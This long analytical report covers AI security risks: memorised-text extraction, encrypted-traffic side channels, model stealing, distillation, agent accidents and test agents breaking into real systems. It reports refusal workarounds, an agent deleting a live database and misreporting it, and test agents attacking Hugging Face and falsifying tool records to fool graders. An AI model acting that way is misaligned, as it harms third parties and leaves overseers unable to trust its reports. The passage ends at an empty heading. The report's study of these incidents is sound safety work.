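Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most other attempts recovered a tenth of the book or less, even though the team had mainly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorised. As a check, they tried a novel published after the models were trained, and the first step failed on all four models. The team tuned the settings separately for each model, so the results don't show which model memorises most.

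GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text by restarting at each chapter and repeating refused requests, so the model still retained memorised text that it had refused to output. They also got past output filters. Claude stopped refusing when they asked for 250 tokens at a time instead of 1,000.

Extracting the book cost $120, more than buying it would, but the results matter for copyright law. A German court has ruled that text memorised in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy, though the ruling is under appeal. The results are less informative about privacy, because famous books appear online in many copies and a private letter may appear only once.

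Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the data before training. This is fairly easy, but it is harder to catch a famous passage that thousands of pages quote in part. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any single record can affect the result. A training procedure is *ε*-differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of every possible outcome by a factor of at most e^*ε*. To achieve this, the training program limits how far one record can shift the weights and adds random noise to each update. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on facts that only a few records contain.

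The guarantee also weakens when a text is repeated. At *ε* = 0.1, one record changes any probability by at most about 11%. For a text that appears in 100 records, the limit is a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which offers hardly any protection. A developer who relies on differential privacy therefore still has to remove duplicates.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Chat services usually send an answer in pieces while the model is still writing it. Encryption hides the text of each piece but not its length:

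size of encrypted piece = size of text + a constant.

An internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi can therefore see how long each piece is and when it arrives. If each piece holds one token, its size gives the token's length. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used a language model to reconstruct plausible sentences from these lengths. The network company Cloudflare responded by adding random padding to its AI products' answers.

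In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise the subject of a question. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering traffic from packet sizes and timings alone. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

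The study scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the subject, and recall is the share of conversations about the subject that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 98% on 12 of the 28 models according to the study's results table, but on 17 according to the study's text. The lowest score was 71.2%, on Amazon's Nova Lite.

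Real eavesdroppers would have to find rare conversations. The study projects that an eavesdropper could identify a fifth of conversations about money laundering on 17 models without any false alarms, even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one. This projection is uncertain because, judging from its figures, each model seems to have been tested on only about 2,340 unrelated conversations. Finding no false alarms among 2,340 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.13%, at 95% confidence. At the upper limit, an eavesdropper would get about 13 false alarms among 10,000 unrelated conversations, with a one-in-five chance of identifying the one about money laundering.

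The study also covered only one subject and only single questions. An eavesdropper who collected more traffic or watched the same person over many conversations might do better. McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, one of the hardest models to protect.

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding in each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
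| Five tokens per piece | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Fake pieces among the real ones | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models the researchers tried. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, which the researchers think probably makes the attack impractical with current methods. Other providers declined to act or did not reply. Sending pieces of equal size at a fixed rate would hide much more, but it would use more bandwidth and delay answers.

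Response times can also reveal another user's prompt. Some services save the work they have done on a prompt and reuse it when someone sends the same opening. An attacker who shares the server can send a guess, and an unusually fast answer suggests that another user has sent the same opening. Storing each user's saved work separately would prevent this, but the service would have to repeat the work when different users send the same opening.

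### How output scores reveal a model's width

A language model's last step turns an internal list of numbers *g* into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying *g* by a fixed matrix *W*:

*z* = *W* · *g*.

The length of *g* is the model's hidden width, *h*. It is usually a few thousand, while a vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens. This difference lets an outsider work out *h* from the scores.

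Suppose the width *h* is 2, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The scores are *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₁ + *g*₂. The third is the sum of the first two, so every list of scores lies on the same plane in three-dimensional space. Two different prompts usually give two independent lists, but any further list is a combination of those two. An outsider can conclude from the scores alone that the width is 2.

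For a real model, the attacker puts the score lists from many prompts side by side in a matrix *Q*. Its rank, the largest number of columns of which none is a combination of the others, can't exceed *h*. With more than *h* varied prompts, the rank almost always equals *h*. Rounding errors keep the additional lists from being exact combinations of earlier ones. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for the point where the independent part of new lists shrinks to the size of rounding errors. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they estimated a width of 2,047.

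No commercial service they knew of returned every score. OpenAI's reported log-probabilities *y* for the five most likely tokens, and let customers add a bias *B* to the scores of chosen tokens. The team used the bias to lift four tokens at a time into the top five beside a reference token *R*. They could then compute each token's score relative to *R*:

*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B*.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers found the widths of its models ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048) for $1 and $2 respectively. Recovering each model's whole matrix *W*, up to an unknown change of coordinates, cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. Finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 to $800, depending on the version. OpenAI confirmed that width but asked the researchers not to publish it.

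A model's width helps a competitor estimate its total size. But nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers before it. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive, using defences like those the team had suggested. One such defence is to refuse requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, since the attack costs about ten times as much when it can't use both together. Removing the bias would take away a feature that customers use to control a model's output. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores so that their rank no longer reveals the width. The changes have to be large enough to hide the drop in *Q* but small enough to keep the answers useful.

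### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without learning anything about its layers. The competitor sends the model many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. In September, it made larger accusations against seven companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The table gives the main figures; those for September come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

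| Accusation | Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million, May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million, May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | over 3.4 million, June to July |

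According to Anthropic, Alibaba's accounts added the same instruction to every request so that Claude would write out its reasoning, which Alibaba then used to train its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that some of these exchanges contained sensitive information about people and companies, which would mean that the copying also leaked conversations.

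Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, request data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. Outsiders can't check this without the records, and Anthropic has an interest in the claim, both as a competitor and as a supporter of export restrictions on China. But others have made similar accusations. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026), and The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* says Google has reported similar attempts. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, five of which were also on Anthropic's list. The figures, even if accurate, don't show how much China's AI sector relies on distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse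 Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out.

It is also debatable when distillation counts as an attack. A single request may look like any customer's, and Anthropic concedes that one of its examples may seem harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times. Anthropic bases its argument on the fake accounts, the broken terms of service and the purpose of the requests. AI developers themselves defend training on copyrighted books without permission as fair use. Training on books raises a copyright question and distillation mainly a contractual one, but in both a company trains on material whose owner objects. The argument for calling distillation an attack is stronger where a company gets around technical protections, as Moonshot allegedly did to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning.

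Usage limits on individual accounts may not stop large-scale copying. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, spread evenly over 3,500 accounts and three months, come to about 470 per account per day, which a busy programming agent could produce. Anthropic therefore looks for similar requests across many accounts, shares evidence with other companies and checks some kinds of customers more strictly. These checks can inconvenience honest customers, and hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers harder for them to verify. Stronger protection of one model may also shift the copying to another. According to Infobae, Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, found its defences too difficult to get past and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

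## Agents that cause harm without an attacker

An agent can delete data, lose money or break into a computer system while it works on a legitimate task, even if nobody attacks it. Such accidents tend to happen when a hazard is within the agent's reach, the agent has more access than the task needs, and there is no check before an action it can't undo.

In July 2025, a programming agent from Replit deleted the live database of another company, SaaStr. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. But its task seemed to need a database change, its development work shared a database with the live site, and it had the login details for that database. The agent then misreported what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

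The main cause is unclear from this account. The model may have been careless, its access too broad or its task unclear, and each problem would need a different fix.

### Rebuilding reported accidents

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations by rebuilding incidents offline. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses language models to find reports, check them against more detailed sources and build simulations. It collected 253 reports, of which 76 needed corrections and two conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. ROGUE-AI then built 108 replications of 96 incidents.

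Nearly every replication has an incident version, which contains the suspected hazard, and a matched control, which lacks only that hazard. In the Replit replication, a user asks an agent to repair a search function during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. In the incident version, the project's tests recreate a table in the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair erases 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Ordinary code checks the result, because agents' reports of what they did are unreliable.

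For a model *M*, the hazard's effect is the difference between two probabilities of harm:

*τ*(*M*) = P(*h* | do(*H*)) − P(*h* | do(not *H*)).

Here *h* is the harm, *H* is the hazard, and "do" means that the experimenter adds or removes the hazard instead of observing whether it is there. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions and 1 of 549 control sessions, so its estimated *τ* is 17.9% − 0.2%, or 17.7 percentage points. Across five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and at most 1% of control sessions.

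In the Replit replication, the models erased the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 controls. The rate varied widely between models. Luna never erased the records, even in 60 further runs, though its true rate could still be up to about 6%. GPT-5.6 Sol never did so in three runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so once in three, so nearly all the deletions must have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The shared database is enough to make some current models delete live data, while others usually respect the code freeze. Without Replit's logs, the simulation can't confirm exactly how the original agent deleted the database.

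Wang and colleagues say they reproduced the reported harm in 89% of their 108 replications. In the main runs, the five current models reproduced it in only 57 (53%). Older or weaker models reproduced it in another 23, and 16 more replications worked after changes such as lengthening the session or adding a product detail missing from the first version. The 53% is therefore a better guide to current models than the 89%, which is the share of these accidents that some model can repeat.

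### Most recorded harm had no attacker

The catalogue contains 72 incidents in which an agent's action caused harm in real use. In 62 of them there was no attacker, and only two involved prompt injection. The most common harm was lost data, in 32 cases. Agents often acted on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy, or took a serious step that a person would have needed approval to take. One payment agent got a token's unit wrong and transferred about $441,000 in cryptocurrency. When an OpenClaw assistant condensed its history to save space, it lost its user's instruction to only suggest deletions, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

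Attackers may cause a larger share of the harm from AI agents than these figures suggest. A company notices a missing database quickly but may never discover or publicise a theft. The count also leaves out cases in which an agent's owner used it maliciously, as in the espionage campaign GTG-1002. Even so, the incidents counted here differ from what researchers demonstrate. Of the 89 demonstrated attacks in the catalogue, 76 were prompt injections.

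The table shows how often three kinds of replication led to harm when the hazard was present.

| Model | Accidents without an attacker | Prompt injection and similar attacks | Malicious or altered tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

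Accidents caused more harm than injections for every model, though the difference was small for DeepSeek. Defences that look for injected instructions can't prevent accidents, which involve no such instructions. But attackers who supplied a tool succeeded more often than accidents or injections caused harm, so the results don't show that malicious attacks are a minor concern.

### Which remedies worked

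Wang and colleagues changed one thing at a time to find out why agents took the harmful step. They tested each model on 7 to 11 replications in which it had usually caused harm, so the rates below are much higher than the overall averages.

| Change | Sessions with harm, range across models |
|---|---|
| No change | 85–98% |
| Neutral note after each tool result | 83–98% |
| Note that gives only the dangerous fact | 58–82% |
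| Note that names the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |
| User repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| A safe method exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67–100% |
| The task names the safe method | 17–60% |

In the Replit case, the full warning said the tests would drop the production database. It had the largest effect on Sonnet 4.6, which caused harm in one of 40 sessions. However, someone has to know about a hazard to warn about it, and a developer who knew the tests used the live database could have given them a separate one. Warnings may be more useful where a tool can automatically detect the danger and report it just before the agent acts.

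Agents don't always draw the right conclusion from what they read. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini, a tool result had shown the hazard, but the agent never mentioned it in its written reasoning before acting. In 22 of DeepSeek's 49 harmful sessions, even a warning right before the harmful step made little difference.

Checks outside the model worked better. None of the five models caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm actions, or when a program tracked where data came from and where it could go. Luna completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234), though the two groups contained different tasks. The simulated user also approved only what the task required, whereas real users may approve actions without checking them.

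A user's own check can also fail to reveal a hazard. In one case, Apple's iCloud had moved the contents of files off a computer and left empty placeholders. An agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Sol and Sonnet 4.6, running inside the commercial programs Codex CLI and Claude Code, each repeated this mistake in all three runs, although they caused no harm in these programs in nine other replications of destructive accidents.

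Most replications ran in simulated settings with a single agent program, so their harm rates may not match those of real products. Where an incident report didn't explain the mechanism, the builders had to reconstruct it. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the original replications, the two versions agreed in only six cases on whether the accident recurred.

### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

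ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working exploit. In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym without the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents exploited flaws in an internal package service to get online, then used login details exposed on the internet to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

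METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI intended to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

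The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own the same day. There had been signs before the break-in. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run but decided not to stop the run. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. It added protections and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later.

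No model had ever solved 198 of the test's tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, agents worked out how to generate the codes that count as proof of success. According to METR, the agents expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the codes, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI had apparently not included such a check, so the agents could have passed without the attack. OpenAI says the agents' motive was instead to find solutions online.

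Agents also tried to hide how they had obtained answers. During a long task, an agent may condense its history into a summary and continue from that, which is called context compaction. OpenAI reports that models sometimes abused this process to deceive automated graders. Misleading text in the summary could also misdirect the agent itself, because it then relies on the summary instead of the full record. In the OpenClaw case, an agent accidentally lost an instruction during compaction.

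OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to falsify tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of falsified tool calls, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR may have missed more elaborate falsification because its team had six days at OpenAI, concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

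Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the first step, in which agents start to communicate. They gave 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents separate tasks and withheld a necessary key from half of them. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When the file instead listed a read-only copy of a software repository, none of the 70 agents posted. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted despite a rule against messaging, though the instructions included a sentence about scoring that is not in the original reports.

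### Anthropic's test agents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and Anthropic later found a fourth. In each test, the model had to find hidden information on a fictional company's computer. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

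Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. The table compares all four incidents.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
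| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the fictional target's name, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published the malicious package and used stolen credentials | Noticed the signs but repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

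Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and began notifying the organisations in the first three cases on 27 July. The two it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Australia's government began an investigation in September 2026 because one of OpenAI's agents had entered official health portals. One of these holds statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Wang and colleagues replicated the incident by giving agents a browser with a saved login for the portal. The five models used the login to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 incident sessions and none of the 30 controls. The result shows that current models readily use access that nobody intended for the task. It doesn't show how much data the real agent read or whether it got in the same way.

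### Faulty tests, excessive access or overreach

The explanation that blames the models least is that people gave them faulty tests. Anthropic, which had told its models that they were offline, initially considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (one in which models don't behave as their developers intend). OpenAI's impossible tasks and shared package service also fit this explanation. OpenAI also reports that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make agents in ExploitGym over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure, though it calls these experiments preliminary.

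Anthropic has since revised its view and now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. In a later assessment, it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the test. When researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

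On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a case involving Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions online during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Excessive access is a better explanation for the Replit and Medicare cases. Kok Tin Gan, head of the security company NyxLab, told PBS that safety increasingly depends on what authority agents have and which actions need approval. Wang and colleagues' results support this view. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained 2%.

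These percentages compare five current models across a wide range of tasks, so they don't mean that better models would barely help. The controls establish that the hazard contributes to the harm, but a careful agent can avoid the harm even when the hazard is present, so both the access and the model can be causes of the same accident. On 63 replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, while the five older models ranged from 15% to 35%.

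The Hugging Face case provides the strongest evidence that agents pursue goals past the limits set for them. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program but gained access to the original and copied it, and the training system rewarded the result. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common during one of the main model's training runs. Agents were more likely to join the message board when they could use more computation on a task.

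Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is compatible with the evidence of overreach, because an agent can accept damage without seeking it. Anthropic likewise found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. OpenAI's agents are harder to classify, because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for other agents, occasionally after those agents had pressured them heavily.

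Isolation would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, regardless of why the models acted as they did, but agents that need internet access for their work can't be isolated. Training has made some difference. In Anthropic's simulation of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate or understate how often they would act harmfully on a real network.

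## How a weakness becomes a serious incident, and how often it has

The damage a weakness causes depends heavily on circumstances such as how many computers install a given package. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI ran on 15 outside systems. The malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that far more computers install, had over 119,000 downloads from the same registry.

### What decides the damage

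Five things matter most: how many systems have the flaw, how often hostile input reaches them, what each system may do, how fast it acts, and what stops it. For one kind of attack, the expected damage is roughly

*N* · *m* · *p* · (1 − *s*) · *c*.

Here *N* is the number of systems with the flaw, *m* is the number of hostile inputs each receives, and *p* is the chance that an input works. A later check, such as asking the user for approval, stops a share *s* of the attacks that work. Each remaining attack causes average harm *c*, which rises with what the system is allowed to do and how much it does before someone intervenes.

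Suppose, with invented numbers, that two million people use a mail assistant. Each person receives one hostile message a month, and each message has a 0.1% chance of working. A user would wait 83 years on average for the first successful attack. But together the assistants read 24 million hostile messages a year, and about 24,000 of them work. If each successful attack costs $300, the total is $7.2 million a year. An approval step that stops 95% of these attacks would lower that to $360,000 without any change to the model.

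Suppose attackers spread one month's messages evenly over a single day. If nobody reacts, about 2,000 work. If the developer blocks the attack after one hour, about 83 work, compared with about 1,000 if blocking it takes twelve hours. A user's approval may come too late if the agent has already acted, so the check has to come before the harmful step.

Averages also don't show whether failures happen together. Suppose two million assistants each receive one malicious message a month. If each message has an independent 0.1% chance of working, close to 2,000 succeed every month. But if all the assistants run the same model and attackers send them all the same message, one wording in a thousand might work on every assistant and the rest on none. The average is still 2,000 successes a month, but decades may pass without any before all two million assistants fail at once.

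### When many firms share one flaw

Suppose 100 firms each use an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the systems are independent, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is 0.01^100, or 10^−200, which is effectively zero. If all the firms use one model with one flaw, that chance is 1%. The expected number of failures in both cases is 100 × 0.01 = 1 per year. The table also includes a case with four unrelated models serving 25 firms each.

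| Arrangement | Expected failures | At least one firm fails | At least 25 fail together | All 100 fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent systems | 1 | 63% | about 10^−27 | 10^−200 |
| Four independent models | 1 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10^−8 |
| One shared model | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Firms that share a model have more years in which none of them fails, so sharing can look safer for a long time. But sharing is worse when the damage grows faster than the number of failures. For example, a hospital whose system fails can send patients to neighbouring hospitals, but not if their systems have failed too.

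The row with four models is too optimistic if attacks transfer between them. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks on the most resistant model transferred to other models at rates of 44% or more. If a flaw in one of the four models affected each of the others with a probability of 44%, the chance that all four fail together would be about 0.01 × 0.44³, or one in 1,200 instead of one in 100 million. Accidents may also coincide, because in the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, harm depended far more on the situation than on the model.

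Sharing a model also has advantages. The provider can repair it for everyone at once, as Microsoft did when it fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and a large provider may be able to afford better defences. If sharing cut the yearly chance of failure to 0.2%, the expected number of firms failing each year would drop from 1 to 0.2, although all 100 firms would still fail together once in 500 years on average.

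One measure of concentration is the chance that two randomly chosen firms use the same model, which is the sum of the squared market shares. If four models had shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it would be 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 30%. The real figure is hard to establish because many firms use a model only through a product they have bought. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, advises operators to make suppliers disclose how their products use AI and where the models run. Developers are also publishing less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field, reports that their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

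Concentration is easier to see in the software around models, where many developers install the same packages, such as LiteLLM. There is less evidence of shared failure in the models themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February review of research on general-purpose AI, says agents with the same base model or tools could fail together, but finds limited evidence of this in deployed systems.

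### Routes to harm in critical services

Operational technology consists of the computers that control physical processes, such as water treatment or the flow of traffic. Engineers often sort these systems into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, for example to spot early signs of equipment trouble. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. Language models are the most open to prompt injection, so the most vulnerable models are usually the furthest from the physical equipment. But some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection.

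Suppose a waterworks uses a predictive model to monitor its pumps. An attacker alters the sensor data, or the plant changes its process and the data no longer resemble what the model was trained on. The model then rates a failing pump as healthy. The operator, who has come to rely on the model, doesn't check, and the pump breaks. CISA describes altered data, changed processes and overreliance as risks to plan for, rather than reporting accidents they have caused. In its fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures, CISA mentions only the risk of replacing equipment too early, although a missed failure could do more harm.

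False alarms can also weaken the operator's check. If a model examines 200 machines every hour and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 examinations, operators get about five false alarms a day and may start to ignore the model's alarms.

The guidance mainly recommends measures that stop a failure. Operators should limit what AI controls without a human in the loop, and keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They should send data out of the plant to the AI system without giving that system lasting access to the plant's network. Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". However, CISA also points out that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills they need for manual control unless they practise, which would make that fallback less reliable.

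Attackers can already harm industrial firms without exploiting weaknesses in AI systems. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works whether or not the firm uses AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a count in which ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose 87% in a year.

In health care, AI errors have caused harm without an attacker. The same review lists misdiagnoses among the documented harms of general-purpose AI and cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. That figure doesn't show how many patients would be harmed, because a doctor may notice the error. An attacker with access to a hospital's document store might cause such errors on purpose by planting false texts, the method used in the PoisonedRAG experiment.

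The table shows the steps by which a weakness could become a serious incident in four services. "Observed" means the step has happened in real use, "demonstrated" means researchers have made it happen in a test, and "argued" means the case for it rests on reasoning.

| Service | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | Operators use predictive models to watch equipment | Observed |
| Industrial control | Altered data or hidden instructions mislead the AI system | Demonstrated on other AI systems, argued for plants |
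| Industrial control | An operator or device acts on the error and causes physical damage | Argued |
| Health care | A model gives a potentially harmful answer | Demonstrated |
| Health care | An AI error leads to a misdiagnosis | Observed |
| Health care | An attacker causes the same error at many hospitals | Argued |
| Transport | Stickers on a road steer a car towards the oncoming lane | Demonstrated |
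| Transport | Attackers use this method to cause crashes | Argued |
| Finance | Fraudsters use deepfakes to pass identity checks | Observed |
| Finance | An agent sends far too much money by mistake | Observed |
| Finance | Agents on one model make the same trades and disrupt a market | Argued |

The evidence is strongest for harm to one patient or one account. Large-scale harm requires several further steps, and an attacker would also have to get past checks that don't depend on the model, such as a doctor's judgement or a bank's payment limit. This protection weakens when a firm removes checks to save time, or when people approve whatever the system proposes.

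### What the incident counts include

Two public databases count AI incidents, and both show a steep rise. The AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions and human editors, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The OECD's monitor finds cases automatically in the news. Its monthly count reached 435 in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326. That average is about eleven times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025, so the total depends greatly on the counting method.

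The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automatic method in which a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the events about AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then check the individual articles, after which around 10 of about 1,000 events a day remain. Because so few remain, even a small error rate matters. If the models classified 0.5% of the unrelated events as incidents or hazards, they would add about five false cases a day. The check of individual articles should catch some of these, but the OECD does not verify the reports independently. An article that appears more than four days after an event may also enter the monitor as a separate case.

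The AI Incident Database's editors produce more careful records but add cases more slowly, and they favour English-language media and prominent events. They also keep adding incidents from earlier years, which probably explains why TechRound (2026), reporting an analysis by the news site Cybernews, gives 346 incidents for 2025 instead of 362.

Neither database was designed to count exploited vulnerabilities. Of the 346 incidents in the Cybernews analysis, 179, or 52%, involved deepfakes. A fraudster who makes a fake video of an actor harms people, but usually does so by using the software as intended, without exploiting a weakness in the model. But thefts carried out through an AI agent may never reach the news.

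Journalists' interests also affect the numbers. An analysis by the AI Incident Database found that robots featured prominently in reports from 2015 to 2018 but much less afterwards, and suggests that attention had shifted. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, found that the share of coverage grew for some of its 14 themes and shrank for others. TIME attributes part of the recent rise in incidents to increased media coverage.

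Dividing incident counts by the amount of AI news corrects for some of this. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation, reports that incidents have stayed stable as a share of all AI-related events, while the OECD's page for the monitor describes a fall in that share. Neither supports the claim that incidents are growing faster than AI news. But AI news includes product launches and investments, so its volume is a poor measure of how much people use AI. The risk per use could have risen or fallen while the share stayed the same.

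Surveys can capture incidents that never made the news. In one by McKinsey and the AI Index, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The share of organisations that rated their incident response as excellent fell from 28% to 18% over the same period (Stanford HAI).

The survey polled business leaders, who may not hear about every incident, and included no responses from China. Its definition of an incident covers harm to health, property and legal rights, so the 8% of firms that reported incidents is not the share that were attacked. The rise from 30% to 50% is only among firms that reported incidents, so it would mean an increase from 24 to 40 for every 1,000 firms surveyed. Firms can report only the incidents they notice, and at least two of the organisations that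 Anthropic's test agents broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

### How much real exploitation there is

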